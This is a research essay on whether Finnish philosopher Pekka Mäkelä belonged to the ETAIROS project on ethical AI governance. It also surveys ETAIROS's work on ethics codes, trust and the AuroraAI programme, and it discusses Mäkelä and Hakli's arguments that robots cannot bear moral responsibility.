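# Pekka Mäkelä and the ETAIROS project on ethical AI governance

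## What ETAIROS was and whether Mäkelä took part

ETAIROS, short for Ethical AI for the Governance of the Society, was a Finnish research project on how public bodies, companies and civil society could use artificial intelligence (AI) ethically. It ran from 2019 to 2025 with funding from the Strategic Research Council (SRC), a Finnish public body that funds research meant to inform policy. Pekka Mäkelä is a philosopher at the University of Helsinki, which was a partner in the project, and he writes on moral responsibility and trust. The public records of the project and of his career do not list him as a member of ETAIROS. They indicate that other Helsinki scholars made up the university's ETAIROS team, and that Mäkelä leads the work on trust in REPAIR, a different SRC project.

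No known document identifies Mäkelä as a member of ETAIROS, though this does not prove that he never was one. The evidence against his membership is fairly good for the second half of the project and thin for the first. Readers could easily assume he was a member because his work and ETAIROS shared a university, a funder, most of their years and much of their subject matter.

Mäkelä came to AI from the philosophy of groups. In the 1990s he was research assistant to Raimo Tuomela, a Helsinki philosopher known for his theory of how people intend and act together, and in 2013 he defended a doctoral thesis on whether a group can bear moral responsibility as a group. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* on the University of Helsinki's research portal, he has held a permanent post as research coordinator at the Helsinki Institute for Social Sciences and Humanities since January 2019, and was its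 vice director from January 2023 to the end of 2025. He also leads RADAR, a research group on robots, AI ethics and datafication, with Raul Hakli, a philosopher who also has a computer science degree. According to the group's page in the University of Helsinki's *People* listing, RADAR goes back to Hakli's return from Aarhus in Denmark, where he had worked on the philosophy of social robots. He and Mäkelä began to write on the subject together, and others joined them.

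### The project

The Research Council of Finland's *Ethical AI for the Governance of the Society (ETAIROS)*, a public description from the project's start, lists four aims. ETAIROS was to develop an approach, based on theory and evidence, to steering the development, use and social effects of AI. It was to identify what helps and hinders responsible use in particular settings. It was also to create and test design and machine-learning processes for ethical AI, and to develop governance practices backed by empirical evidence. The intended users were policymakers, regulators and organisations that wanted to regulate themselves.

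ETAIROS used "governance" to mean both governing AI and governing by means of AI. Its Finnish status report (ETAIROS, 2019) treated the two as one problem, with large risks and great promise. The SRC funded the project under a theme on the changing role of public authority and the possibilities of steering society. The status report argued that new research was needed because many people had drafted ethical guidelines for AI, but only a few had studied what happens when someone applies them to a system in actual use. It dealt mainly with narrow AI and placed general AI beyond the foreseeable future, a judgement that now looks mistaken.

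The project presented an overview paper from the same autumn, *Ethical AI for the Governance of the Society* (2019), at a technology ethics seminar in Turku. The paper broke the governance problem into more specific tasks. Different sectors of society and administration need a shared understanding of how to implement and regulate AI. Levels of government have to coordinate with one another. Somebody also has to balance "hard" mechanisms such as binding law with "soft" ones such as guidelines, and the balance may differ between organisations.

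ETAIROS divided its practical work into six thematic areas:

- **Societal stability** covered monitoring for public safety. The main question was whether anyone could build a system that learns continuously from real-time data about what people are doing, and whether its use could be ethical.
- **Autonomous systems** dealt with how people and such systems interact, chiefly in transport, and with AI as a co-worker.
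- **National security** asked whether existing ethical rules and operating models in defence and security were still adequate.
- **Social and health services** looked for ways in which AI systems could support the patient's or client's own activity.
- **Ageing** examined home care and assisted living from the side of clients, relatives, care staff and service providers.
- **Holistic governance** drew the other areas together, with the emphasis on law and society.

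The project worked by bringing officials, experts, citizens and firms into the research. It held "co-innovation forums", the first on 7 October 2019, and planned open discussion events alongside them. Its collaborators included ministries and municipalities, and its publications included a 2021 Research Council of Finland policy brief, *Suomeen tarvitaan vastuullisuutta korostava tekoälypolitiikka* ("Finland needs an AI policy that emphasises responsibility").

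A philosopher of responsibility could plainly have worked on ETAIROS. The project named ethics and responsibility as principles running through all its work, and put moral philosophy near the top of a long list of disciplines, alongside computer science, law, psychology and safety research. But the list doesn't name any researchers, so it shows only that the consortium included some moral philosophers.

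Six organisations made up the ETAIROS consortium, which Tampere University led. The City of Espoo's *Partners*, a page for a Finnish AI event at which ETAIROS presented results, lists them as Tampere University, the University of Helsinki, the VTT Technical Research Centre of Finland, the University of Jyväskylä, the University of Turku and a company, 4FRONT Ltd. VTT's own record of the project, *Ethical AI for the Governance of the Society*, omits 4FRONT and dates the project from 1 June 2019 to 31 August 2025. The project had two phases. Tampere University's *Ethical AI for the Governance of the Society (ETAIROS)* confirms that the first ended on 31 August 2022 and the second began the next day.

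The SRC decided on the money for the second phase on 13 June 2022. Research.fi's *Ethical AI for the Governance of the Society (ETAIROS)*, an entry in Finland's national register of research funding, gives the grants by partner:

| Partner | Second-phase grant |
|---|---|
| VTT Technical Research Centre of Finland | €962,980 |
| Tampere University (leader) | €489,382 |
| University of Helsinki | €330,008 |
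| University of Jyväskylä | €205,458 |
| University of Turku | €140,406 |

These grants total €2,128,234. VTT received nearly half and Helsinki a little under a sixth, while 4FRONT has no separate grant in this phase. Helsinki's grant would pay for a small team for three years, and the university's staff records also suggest that a small team did the work.

### The evidence on membership

In the awards and grants section of his CV, Mäkelä lists three recent projects in which he is principal investigator: ERROR-AI, on responsibility for what robots and AI systems do; S-FACTOR, a Nordic project on robots that facilitate group work; and Trust and Value-Sensitive Design, his part of REPAIR. ETAIROS does not appear anywhere in the CV. The most similar name there is HYTEAIRO, a separate Finnish programme in which he was one of the university's representatives.

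Mäkelä's CV does not mention ETAIROS, which makes it very unlikely that he led Helsinki's share of the project in its first phase. He lists three grants as principal investigator and would hardly have left out a fourth on the same subject. The omission is also some evidence against a smaller role, because the CV lists six projects in which he was a researcher under someone else. But those were all jobs, and the last ended in 2012. He had a permanent post by the time ETAIROS began, so a minor part in a colleague's project would have changed neither his employer nor his list of grants. The latest talk in the CV is from November 2023, so the CV is a poor guide to the last year and a half of ETAIROS.

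Mäkelä did hold an SRC grant, for the REPAIR project. The University of Helsinki lists it under the short title "Mäkelä Pekka STN 10/22 - 09/25", where STN is the SRC's Finnish abbreviation, with funding of €279,351. The grant began and ended one month later than ETAIROS's second phase, so anyone who knew only that Mäkelä had SRC money for work on AI and trust in those years could easily assume it was for ETAIROS. The record does not rule out a role in both projects, but the REPAIR grant fully accounts for his connection with the SRC, which was the main reason for suspecting a role in ETAIROS.

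RADAR's list of projects supports the same conclusion. The University of Helsinki's *Funded RADAR projects* page goes back to 2019 and includes work that began in September 2026. Its nine entries include ERROR-AI, Mäkelä's part of REPAIR, and a project on robots capable of acting ethically that began in June 2019, the same month as ETAIROS, but not ETAIROS itself. The list also includes projects that RADAR does not run, such as a European training partnership on AI ethics in healthcare that the University of Macerata in Italy hosts, with Helsinki as one of several partners. If RADAR as a group had been Helsinki's contribution to ETAIROS, the project would almost certainly be on the list. The list does not show whether an individual member was involved on the side.

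The evidence about who did represent Helsinki is more telling than these absences. The University of Helsinki page of Jaana Hallamaa, a social ethicist, lists an SRC project that ran from 1 September 2022 to 31 August 2025, the exact dates of ETAIROS's second phase. Hallamaa is the project manager, and Taina Kalliokoski and T. Tekoniemi are the participants. Identifying this project as ETAIROS is an inference from the funder and dates, not the title, but it is a strong one because Hallamaa and Kalliokoski had already written about ETAIROS in public. They published an article on AI and safety with Raine Haikarainen in a Finnish science magazine, and the introduction to their *Tekoälyteknologiat ja turvallisuus* (2021) presents its questions, about how digital systems make activities safer while creating new kinds of risk, as ones that ETAIROS was investigating.

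The same article is the best clue to who was on Helsinki's team in the first phase. Hallamaa's page also lists a research project that started on 1 August 2019, two months into ETAIROS, with Hallamaa as manager and Haikarainen and Kalliokoski as principal investigators. The same three people wrote the article. It is reasonable to suppose that they were the core of Helsinki's team from the beginning and that Tekoniemi joined for the second phase, but the records contain no complete list of Helsinki's first-phase staff.

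The one institutional link between Mäkelä and ETAIROS is the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), a national centre that Aalto University, the University of Helsinki and VTT set up. In autumn 2019 FCAI started a research programme on the social and ethical side of AI. One of its questions was whether AI systems could be morally responsible for their actions and, if not, who is, which is Mäkelä's subject. FCAI's poster for the programme, *AI in Society* (2019), lists ETAIROS among five projects already under way. Another of the five, on robots as ethical agents, seems to be the RADAR project from the same year under a slightly different name. Petri Ylikoski, the professor who coordinated the programme, belongs to RADAR and has written papers with Mäkelä. FCAI also named Mäkelä and Hakli among the first members of the FCAI Society, a group of scholars and artists.

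So Mäkelä and the ETAIROS researchers belonged to the same professional network and quite possibly met at the same events, but they had no closer link than that. The programme included projects with separate funders and staff, and being in the FCAI Society did not make someone part of ETAIROS.

The other partners' lists of people are of limited help. VTT's entry for *Ethical AI for the Governance of the Society* (2019), a presentation at an FCAI event, lists Jaana Leikas as manager and nine participants, but it covers only VTT staff. The partners' records also may not show everyone who took part. Northumbria University's *ETAIROS* page lists Gilbert Cockton, from that British university, on the project from 2019 to 2021, although Northumbria was not one of the six organisations. ETAIROS could likewise have included a philosopher from another part of the University of Helsinki without leaving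 much trace in the university's project register.

A few sources still need to be checked to settle whether Mäkelä took part, including the consortium's own website and the national funding register. The register lists partners' grants under a person's name. It names Pertti Saariluoma for the Jyväskylä grant, and its Swedish version, Forskning.fi, names Leikas for VTT's in the entry *Ethical AI for the Governance of the Society (ETAIROS)*. Helsinki's second-phase grant has the decision number 352443, and the register should name its holder.

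The acknowledgements in Mäkelä's papers from 2019 onwards are probably the most promising source, since researchers normally thank a funder even for a small contribution. An ETAIROS paper can be recognised by its grant number. The editorial *Governance AI ethics* (2022), for example, acknowledges grant 327354 from the Academy of Finland, now the Research Council. In the second phase each partner had its own number, from 352441 to 352445. The first phase may well have followed the same pattern, so a search should also cover the numbers on either side of 327354. An acknowledgement of any of these grants in a paper by Mäkelä would be direct evidence that ETAIROS had supported his work.

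## What ETAIROS concluded about responsibility and trust in public-sector AI

Researchers from Helsinki, Tampere, VTT and elsewhere wrote the main ETAIROS publications on responsibility and trust, but Mäkelä was not among them. The most philosophical is *AI Ethics as Applied Ethics* (2022), by Jaana Hallamaa and Taina Kalliokoski of the University of Helsinki. They asked why ethical codes for AI have had so little influence, and suggested that the codes may rest on a mistaken idea of what applied ethics is.

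The article acknowledges ETAIROS grant 327352, so it counts as a project result. Since both authors work at Helsinki, this is probably the university's grant number for the first phase, and the one to look for in Mäkelä's papers from those years.

### Why ethical codes have had little effect

By "codes" Hallamaa and Kalliokoski mean the guidelines, declarations and checklists that governments, companies and professional bodies publish, not the work of academic philosophers. Their argument has five steps:

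1. The codes differ in content but share a method. They set out general values and principles, and designers are supposed to apply these to the cases they meet. The main example is the 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI by the European Commission's expert group, which run from high ideals down to checklists.
2. The method has had little effect. In a 2018 study by McNamara and colleagues, software engineers and students who had read the ethical code of a large computing association made much the same decisions as those who had not.
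3. The usual remedies keep the same method. Some ethicists want to train designers in virtue, and others want a professional oath or better checklists. All of these depend on individuals applying ethics at work, where they are short of time and their employers need to make a profit.
4. Bioethics, the best-established field of applied ethics, doesn't actually work by deduction. Bioethicists with rival moral theories often recommend the same thing in practice, while others who share a theory disagree. Their recommendations therefore can't simply follow from their theories.
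5. AI suits the method even less than medicine does. AI systems form part of larger arrangements of people, rules and machines, and nobody can predict how the whole will behave from its parts. AI also has no common purpose comparable to health, and no settled professional roles like those of doctors and nurses.

They conclude, cautiously, that this idea of applied ethics may be one reason why the codes have had so little influence.

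They propose borrowing instead from fields that improve what people do without calling it ethics. Safety researchers assume that people make mistakes, and over the decades their focus has moved from faulty machines to operators, then to organisations and whole systems. Impact assessment measures an activity's actual effects, including unintended harm. The "theory of change", a planning method that Carol Weiss named in 1995, requires planners to state how they expect their actions to produce the intended result, so that they can find out which assumptions failed. Systems theory connects these approaches. The proposal shifts attention from the individual designer's conscience to the organisation and the system, but it does not settle who should answer for a harm when nobody meets the usual conditions for blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

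Hallamaa and Kalliokoski's argument is weakest where it infers from the codes' poor record that the idea of ethics behind them is faulty. McNamara's result is what one would expect if the only problem were that nobody enforces the codes, an explanation they mention themselves. They also have no evidence that their own methods would do better. Their one example from AI research is discouraging, since a conference required authors to state the social impact of their work, but the authors had little guidance and may have felt pressure to stress the benefits.

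According to their history of bioethics, some bioethicists tried to replace principles with reasoning from individual cases, and critics replied that no one can decide what to do from a description of a case without adding at least one value or principle. Likewise, a safety analysis can show that a system will send more teenagers to a clinic, but not whether that is good. This hardly matters in aviation, where everyone agrees that crashes are bad, but people often disagree about the goals of public services.

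Emanuele Ratti, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, has defended principles against similar criticism, though not against Hallamaa and Kalliokoski in particular. In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025), he separates work that compares what AI systems do with values a society already holds, work that builds values into the systems, and work on how AI and practices such as medicine or teaching change each other. He places principles in the first category. He thinks critics who call them too abstract to implement are treating them as engineering instructions. People weigh principles against one another, like the articles of a constitution, and each community then has to turn them into detailed standards.

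This defence only partly answers the Helsinki argument. If a code is only meant to set out values for a community to work with, we shouldn't expect reading it to change an engineer's decisions. But many codes are presented as practical help for designers, and it is fair to judge those by whether they help. Ratti also relies on a community to put a code's values into practice, and Hallamaa and Kalliokoski give reasons to doubt that AI has a community comparable to medicine's. They object to deducing answers from principles, but speak well of bioethicists who adjust principles and judgements about cases until the two fit. Their argument therefore holds up fairly well against codes meant to guide designers, but it doesn't show that principles in general are useless.

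### The 2021 policy brief

ETAIROS's 2021 policy brief, *Suomeen tarvitaan koordinoitu, vastuullisuutta korostava tekoälypolitiikka*, dealt with responsibility at the level of government. Emmi Koskimies, Mika Nieminen, Jari Stenvall, Jaana Hallamaa, Jaana Leikas and Henrikki Salo-Pöntinen wrote it. For the brief, the project interviewed decision-makers in the public and private sectors about what they expected and needed in order to use AI ethically. The brief does not give the number of interviews or explain how the team chose the interviewees, so it is hard to tell how widely Finnish decision-makers shared these views.

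The obstacles included excessive caution, a lack of skills, and uncertainty about how to use AI responsibly. The authors also found that nobody in Finland had clear responsibility for coordinating AI policy. Public bodies had started many pilot projects but had not tied them closely to national or regional programmes. There were also tensions between the state and the municipalities. People complained that regulation was slow, yet feared that new laws would hold back innovation. The authors recommended regulating the effects of AI instead of particular technologies.

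They made five proposals:

- The government should appoint a national AI advisory council, perhaps attached to the existing Economic Council, to shape responsible AI policy, recommend measures and monitor them.
- A growth programme for AI should combine existing funding, guidance and training.
- Companies and public bodies should work together in stronger networks, or "ecosystems".
- Public bodies should assess the effects of AI both before and after they introduce it, with clear criteria and indicators.
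- Schools, universities and adult education should teach the technical and social skills that AI requires.

The proposal on assessing effects is the closest to what Hallamaa and Kalliokoski recommended a year later. However, the brief's main argument for responsibility is economic. It puts Finland's total funding for AI at about €215 million, compared with the €1.5 billion that France planned to invest by 2022, and suggests that a small country could stand out by combining growth with responsibility. In their article, Hallamaa and Kalliokoski remark that the European guidelines mix two pictures of human beings, one as economic competitors and the other from the humanistic tradition. The brief, which Hallamaa co-wrote, mixes them too. Mixing them isn't incoherent, but it leaves officials without guidance when the responsible choice would reduce growth.

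There is little sign that the advisory council was ever set up. In September 2025 the ministries' joint digital office, which had received the task at the prime minister's round table on AI, was still comparing ways to coordinate AI policy (Digitoimisto, 2025). It interviewed representatives of France, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Spain, Sweden and Denmark, and then proposed a model for the Finnish government. The government would probably not have needed this exercise if it already had a working national council. The brief had cited France and the United Kingdom as examples four years earlier.

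Prime Minister Petteri Orpo then appointed Arto Tenhunen in April 2026 to look for ways to speed up the use of AI in public services. The appointment decision, Valtioneuvoston kanslia's *Tiekartta tekoälyn hyödyntämisen vauhdittamiseksi julkisissa palveluissa* (2026), gave him until 31 October. The idea of a growth programme also has a rough counterpart in Valtioneuvosto's *Digipaneelin loppuraportti* (2026), the final report of a government panel on digitalisation, which recommends measures to strengthen growth and competitiveness through data and new technologies. It is unclear whether the brief influenced any of this, since a government could easily have decided to pursue coordination and growth without ETAIROS.

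### AuroraAI

AuroraAI was a Finnish state programme that tried to put many of these ambitions into practice. The Ministry of Finance began developing it in 2017. The network would use AI to direct people to suitable public and private services at turning points in life, such as starting school, having children or retiring. Its most ambitious part was DigiMe, a digital profile covering a person's health, education, work, income and social ties. The system would use this profile and data on similar people to recommend services, much as a streaming platform recommends films.

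*Governing Ethical AI Transformation* (Leikas, Johri, Latvanen, Wessberg and Hahto, 2022) describes how the programme's Ethics Board dealt with these plans. Only Leikas and Wessberg, both of VTT, acknowledge ETAIROS funding, so the study is only partly an ETAIROS result. It is also an insider's view, because the authors' employers included the Ministry of Finance and Finland's digital agency, and both the agency and VTT were represented on the board.

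The study describes the board's discussions and contains no data on how the system affected its users. AuroraAI set up the board in autumn 2020 with members from 15 organisations, including universities, ministries, charities, a technology industry association and the Lutheran Church. They held six themed meetings in 2020 and 2021 and wrote two reports for the programme's leaders. They worked by anticipating unintended effects, bringing in people who could speak for users, and consulting experts in ethics, technology, law and the social sciences.

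The board liked the idea of helping people find services and of joining up services around life events, but it also raised several problems:

- DigiMe used eight dimensions of wellbeing that Joseph Stiglitz and colleagues had proposed in 2009 for judging policies. AuroraAI applied them to individuals, which was probably not what Stiglitz and his colleagues had in mind.
- A low threshold for recommendations could send teenagers with ordinary troubles to mental health services that already had waiting times of weeks or months.
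- People needed a fair amount of skill to describe their situation, understand what sharing their data meant and judge the recommendations. The service might therefore help the most capable and leave others behind.
- The early plans promised anonymity, but the system could learn whether its advice worked only by following the same people over time. That required accounts and stored profiles.
- It was unclear how users could see which organisations held their data, or block one of them.

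Leikas and colleagues also doubted that the board could still change the programme's aims, because it started work after others had largely fixed the concept and the technical plans. They mention open suspicions of "ethics washing", the use of ethics as decoration. The programme had not involved citizens in the design, apart from the charities on the board. Its leaders argued that there was no point in putting the grand vision to the public yet because it lay decades away. Leikas and colleagues replied that the public should be able to judge the vision now, because it was the reason for the current work.

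The programme ended at the start of 2023, and that November an ethics board at FCAI, the national AI centre, held a panel on its lessons. Santeri Räisänen, a doctoral researcher in technology studies, reported on the panel in FCAI's *What we learned from AuroraAI*. Niko Ruostetsaari of the Ministry of Finance called the programme an experiment that had mainly taught officials about the legal limits on government use of data in the EU. Tommi Mikkonen, a professor of software engineering, praised its start-up spirit and advised starting small. Wessberg, the only panellist with a documented link to ETAIROS, said the biggest lesson was how vital responsible design is. The sociologist Aaro Tupasela asked whether many of the promised services needed AI. He also warned the state to be very careful about nudging people towards choices it thinks good for them.

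The panel disagreed even about what AuroraAI was. Ruostetsaari dismissed the criticisms by Wessberg and Tupasela as "dystopian fantasy" about early plans that nobody had carried out. When someone in the audience asked what the network had cost and achieved, the ministry answered that the technology had cost €10 million and that the results were available online. According to Räisänen, the results were very modest. The working system was an add-on to Zekki, a website where young people answer ten questions about their wellbeing. The AI recommended only one service, outreach youth work, whatever they answered. The ministry planned to switch it off at the end of 2023.

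The board had worried that the threshold for recommendations might be too low, and the finished system in effect had none. This gives some support to Hallamaa and Kalliokoski's proposal. If the programme's leaders had had to set out how a recommendation would improve someone's life, step by step, and check each step, they would probably have noticed early that the answers made no difference. But Tupasela's warning about nudging would apply equally to a system that worked perfectly, and no safety analysis can resolve it.

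### Work on trust

The publication on VTT's research portal that deals most directly with trust in AI is probably not an ETAIROS result. In *On the Meaning of Trust, Reasons of Fear*, Espinosa-Leal and Stocchetti (2025) argued that talk of "trustworthy" AI makes technology seem human and people seem less human, and that this serves a market ideology. They expect debates about trustworthy AI, which try to calm the resulting fears, to fail as long as those debates ignore ideology. VTT's record names no funder, and a listing on the portal is not enough to connect the publication with ETAIROS.

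Hallamaa, Haikarainen and Kalliokoski presented their 2021 article on safety as part of ETAIROS. In it they criticised an argument by Bryant W. Smith, who writes on the ethics of automated driving. Smith reasons that manufacturers should not sell unreasonably dangerous automated vehicles and that US law defines what counts as unreasonable, so the safety of an automated vehicle is a matter of whether its maker deserves trust. Hallamaa and colleagues objected that this hides the real risks, many of which lie in how people and machines work together, and that finding those risks takes testing, simulation and correction.

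Their main example was the Boeing 737 MAX. Two crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a sensor fault disrupted the flight control system. The pilots could not respond properly because they did not know the system had been changed. Boeing had kept quiet about the changes so that airlines would not have to pay for extra training, and the authorities had supervised the company poorly. Airlines and passengers had good reason to trust the industry, since large international carriers had no accidents in 2017. The example shows well why a good reputation cannot replace inspection, but it concerns a private manufacturer, and the authors did not test the idea on a public service.

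The project's other statement on trust is brief. In the editorial *Governance AI ethics*, Rebekah Rousi, Pertti Saariluoma and Mika Nieminen wrote that people's trust requires reliability, consistency and plans for when things go wrong. They cited a 2018 paper by Saariluoma, Karvonen and Rousi for this point, so the idea predates the project.

Leikas and colleagues took evidence on what citizens want from an interview study of 21 Finnish residents by Drobotowicz, Kauppinen and Kujala (2021), which they do not present as ETAIROS work. The participants wanted to know why a public AI service existed, how it would affect them and others, and who would see their data. They also wanted the option of talking to a person. They cared more about what a service was doing and why than about how it worked. Few mentioned bias or fairness, which are among the most common themes in published guidelines.

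## Mäkelä on who is responsible when machines act

Mäkelä has written about AI and responsibility mainly with Hakli. Their central claim is that a robot could not be morally responsible for what it does, however capable its engineers made it.

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, begin with the responsibility gap. On a view that goes back to Aristotle, people are responsible for an action only if they control it and know what they are doing. When they hand decisions to a system that learns, they give up some of that control and knowledge, and even the programmers often can't predict how the system will behave after training. Hakli and Mäkelä think that dividing responsibility among the designers, owners and users doesn't help, because even together they lack the necessary control and knowledge. Harm may then occur for which nobody seems to be responsible,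 and some philosophers have suggested that the machine itself should be held responsible.

According to the philosopher Marc Champagne, Daniel Tigard denies that the responsibility gap exists, while Peter Königs thinks it is real but harmless. Hakli and Mäkelä take the gap seriously and argue that blaming the machine cannot close it.

### The argument from history

Hakli and Mäkelä's *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016) contains an earlier version of the argument. It has three premises and a conclusion:

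1. Only an autonomous agent is fit to be held morally responsible.
2. Whether an agent is autonomous depends partly on how it came to have its values and capacities.
3. A robot gets its values and capacities from engineering, and this kind of history undermines autonomy.
4. Therefore even a robot with every capacity of a moral agent would not be fit to be held responsible.

"Autonomous" here has its philosophical meaning of self-governing, which includes being able to examine one's own desires and values and to endorse or change them. Engineers use the word differently, as in "autonomous vehicle", for a machine that perceives, learns and acts without an operator.

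The second premise comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who defends it with a story about two colleagues. Ann works twelve hours a day at philosophy and loves it. Beth is just as talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele judges that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they no longer differ psychologically in any relevant way. If he is right, only their histories can explain the difference.

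Mele calls a value compelled if the agent cannot get rid of it, even indirectly, and did not arrange for this to be so. He extends the idea to an agent that a devil creates with such values already in place. The agent had no earlier self for the devil to override, but its values are still compelled. Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot is in much the same position as this agent.

Most arguments against robot responsibility rest on the premise that it requires a capacity robots lack, such as understanding or the ability to suffer. Roboticists can reply that they will build that capacity into the next model. Hakli and Mäkelä instead grant that robots could have all such capacities, including consciousness, emotions and critical reflection, so progress in AI since 2019 doesn't refute their argument. But this means their whole argument depends on the robot's history.

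In 2016 they described their aim as diagnostic: to explain the common intuition that robots aren't moral agents. The 2019 paper makes a stronger claim, that products of engineering cannot have the autonomy that responsibility requires.

### The comparison with groups

The argument grew out of Mäkelä's earlier work on groups. Hakli and Mäkelä think groups are a better comparison for robots than animals. Animals differ from adult humans in rationality, which is what matters for responsibility, and comparing robots to animals tends to lead to questions about how we should treat robots. Groups and robots can both reason and outdo individuals at some tasks, and both are made by people.

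In a 2007 article, Mäkelä argued that it is unfair to hold a group responsible in its own right. A company or committee can have aims and beliefs that differ from those of its members, and many philosophers take this as a sign that it is itself an agent. Mäkelä replies that the members want it to work that way. They set the group's purpose, which becomes the core of its values, and they design its decision procedure. The group also acts only through them, and they control their own part in what it does. Ultimate responsibility therefore stays with the members.

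Only half of the argument about groups applies to robots. People design the purposes and decision-making of both, but a robot eventually starts to act without them, which a group never does. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore need Mele's account, which is meant to show that the design alone undermines autonomy, even after the designers have stopped controlling the robot.

### Does responsibility require autonomy?

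Dane Gogoshin, a philosopher in RADAR, rejects the first premise. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) follows P. F. Strawson, who tied being responsible to being a suitable target of practices such as praise, blame and resentment. She argues that in these practices we respond to behaviour, since we can't observe other people's motives, we seldom ask about them unless something has gone wrong, and the explanations we get are unreliable.

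Gogoshin argues that blame also works largely by conditioning. If a man breaks a promise to help a friend move because he wants to see the end of a match, his friend's resentment gives him a reason to keep his promises in future. But that reason is the unpleasantness of being resented, which isn't what makes breaking promises wrong. Our practices of blame therefore require only that people reliably follow moral rules. If engineers can build a robot that does so, it is responsible and belongs to the moral community. Gogoshin doesn't think such a robot would be autonomous. In her view, upbringing and social pressure also "weakly" program people, who can still change course, and we hold them responsible despite this programming.

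She concedes that a robot could not feel guilt or be forgiven, so blaming it would leave a "blame vacuum" and might lead to scapegoating. She proposes setting up institutions to answer for robots and others who can't answer for themselves, including some human beings.

To some extent the two sides mean different things by "responsible". Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the debate about gaps repeats older disputes over how much weight to give reactions such as resentment, and this disagreement is a good example. Gogoshin's account is also least useful in the cases that prompted the debate. She holds that adults who constantly break moral rules lack the capacity that makes people responsible. By the same standard, a robot that kept causing harm wouldn't be responsible. A normally reliable robot that failed once would be responsible, but she allows that there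 might be no point in blaming it. Anyone who wants to know who deserves blame for a harm will find the first premise hard to give up.

### Does history matter?

Those who think that only an agent's present make-up counts will say that the new Beth is responsible for what she does. Others accept Mele's verdict on Beth but doubt that it extends to agents whom somebody designed from the start. In one of Mele's later cases, a goddess creates a zygote so that the man it becomes will bring about a certain event thirty years later. Philosophers disagree about whether he is responsible. In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) applies the main replies to such cases to robots and argues that every mainstream theory of responsibility allows designed agents to be responsible. Some theories restrict the design much more than others. If Gudmunsen is right, requirements about an agent's history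 limit how engineers could build a responsible robot but don't show that they can't.

Christian List also leaves history out, and like Mäkelä he starts from groups. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he treats companies and states as real agents because social scientists cannot explain their behaviour otherwise. He suggests that a group agent is a kind of AI that runs on people instead of electronics. Groups also create responsibility gaps. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List would hold the company itself responsible.

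List thinks an agent can be responsible only if it can make moral judgements about its choices and act on them, has the information it needs to do so, and controls what it chooses. He doesn't infer that an agent is responsible merely because there would otherwise be a responsibility gap, and he points out that a hurricane isn't responsible for the damage it does. He thinks some companies meet the three conditions, through ethics committees for example, and that nothing in principle stops an AI system from meeting them.

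List read the same literature as Hakli and Mäkelä, thanks them both for written comments, and cites their 2019 paper as the opposing view. The disagreement is easiest to see in Beth's case. List mentions brainwashing as an example of how an agent can lack information, but Beth can know everything about her job and her choices and still have values that somebody else put there. List's conditions would apparently make her responsible, and anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to side with Hakli and Mäkelä.

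Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) argue in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* that corporations and AI agents differ too much for one to serve as a model for the other. Aku Visala, writing in Finnish, warns that if a system could itself be responsible, its makers, programmers and users might in the worst case escape responsibility for what it does. To prevent this, List proposes regulation that would allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if they are fit to be held responsible or their legal representatives take on full responsibility. Where neither is realistic, he suggests making owners or operators pay for any harm, regardless of fault. Hakli and Mäkelä could accept most of these rules, since the rules on human liability do not depend on whether a machine can deserve blame.

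### Is engineering different from upbringing?

An obvious objection to the third premise is that nobody chooses their genes or their parents. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that outside causes may determine a person's character as fully as a robot's, but they reply that what matters is the kind of cause. They imagine a soldier's son who takes over his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years of killing, he begins to question what he is doing, goes through a crisis, and ends up a peace activist. The story is believable about a man, but they doubt that we could even imagine it about a robot.

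This reply fits badly with their concession that the robot can reflect critically on its values and adopt the ones it thinks reasons best support, as the soldier's son did. If the robot can't shed its original values, it seems to lack a capacity that the son has. The argument would then rest on a missing capacity, which is the kind of argument they set out to avoid.

Hakli and Mäkelä also follow Mele in saying that compulsion doesn't need an agent behind it. If so, evolution can compel people just as an engineer can. People are born averse to pain and disposed to love their children, and few could rid themselves of either trait. Hakli and Mäkelä need to explain why such traits don't harm human autonomy. They could say that compulsion harms autonomy only when it serves someone else's purpose, which would fit the comparison with groups, but they have already said that no other agent is needed.

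List's comparison with parents is a weaker challenge. He notes that parents help make their children who they are, but we don't normally hold them responsible for what their adult children do. The comparison shows that a made agent can be distinct from its makers, but not that it acquired its values in the right way.

Hakli and Mäkelä argue that learning after deployment doesn't give a robot a history of its own, because a robot needs a goal before it can learn anything. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the system learns to maximise a reward, and its engineers decide what earns that reward. Everything it learns serves a goal that they chose and that it can't drop.

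This is a good answer for a machine whose every action traces back to such a goal. But children also need inborn drives to learn, and they sometimes grow up to reject what those drives first led them to. Many AI systems also stop receiving rewards once their training ends, so it is less clear which goal they are unable to drop. The argument undermines responsibility only for actions rooted in compelled values, so to exclude every possible robot, Hakli and Mäkelä would have to show that all of a robot's actions are rooted in such values.

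### Can people and machines share responsibility?

Even if a machine can't be responsible alone, it might share responsibility when it acts with people. F. Allan Hanson holds that most actions belong to wider agencies made up of people and things. On this view, a student who finds a book through an online catalogue acts together with the catalogue. In *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency*, Hanson proposes that moral responsibility should belong to the whole agency, since he regards it as a kind of causal responsibility. Christian Neuhäuser suggests that people and robots can form a hybrid agent that is responsible as a group, with the robot bearing some responsibility for its part.

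In their 2019 paper, Hakli and Mäkelä reject both ideas. They argue that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partly responsible either. They also deny that a hybrid group could be morally responsible as a whole, as Mäkelä's view of groups would suggest. If a committee isn't fit to be held responsible in its own right, replacing some of its members with machines is unlikely to change that.

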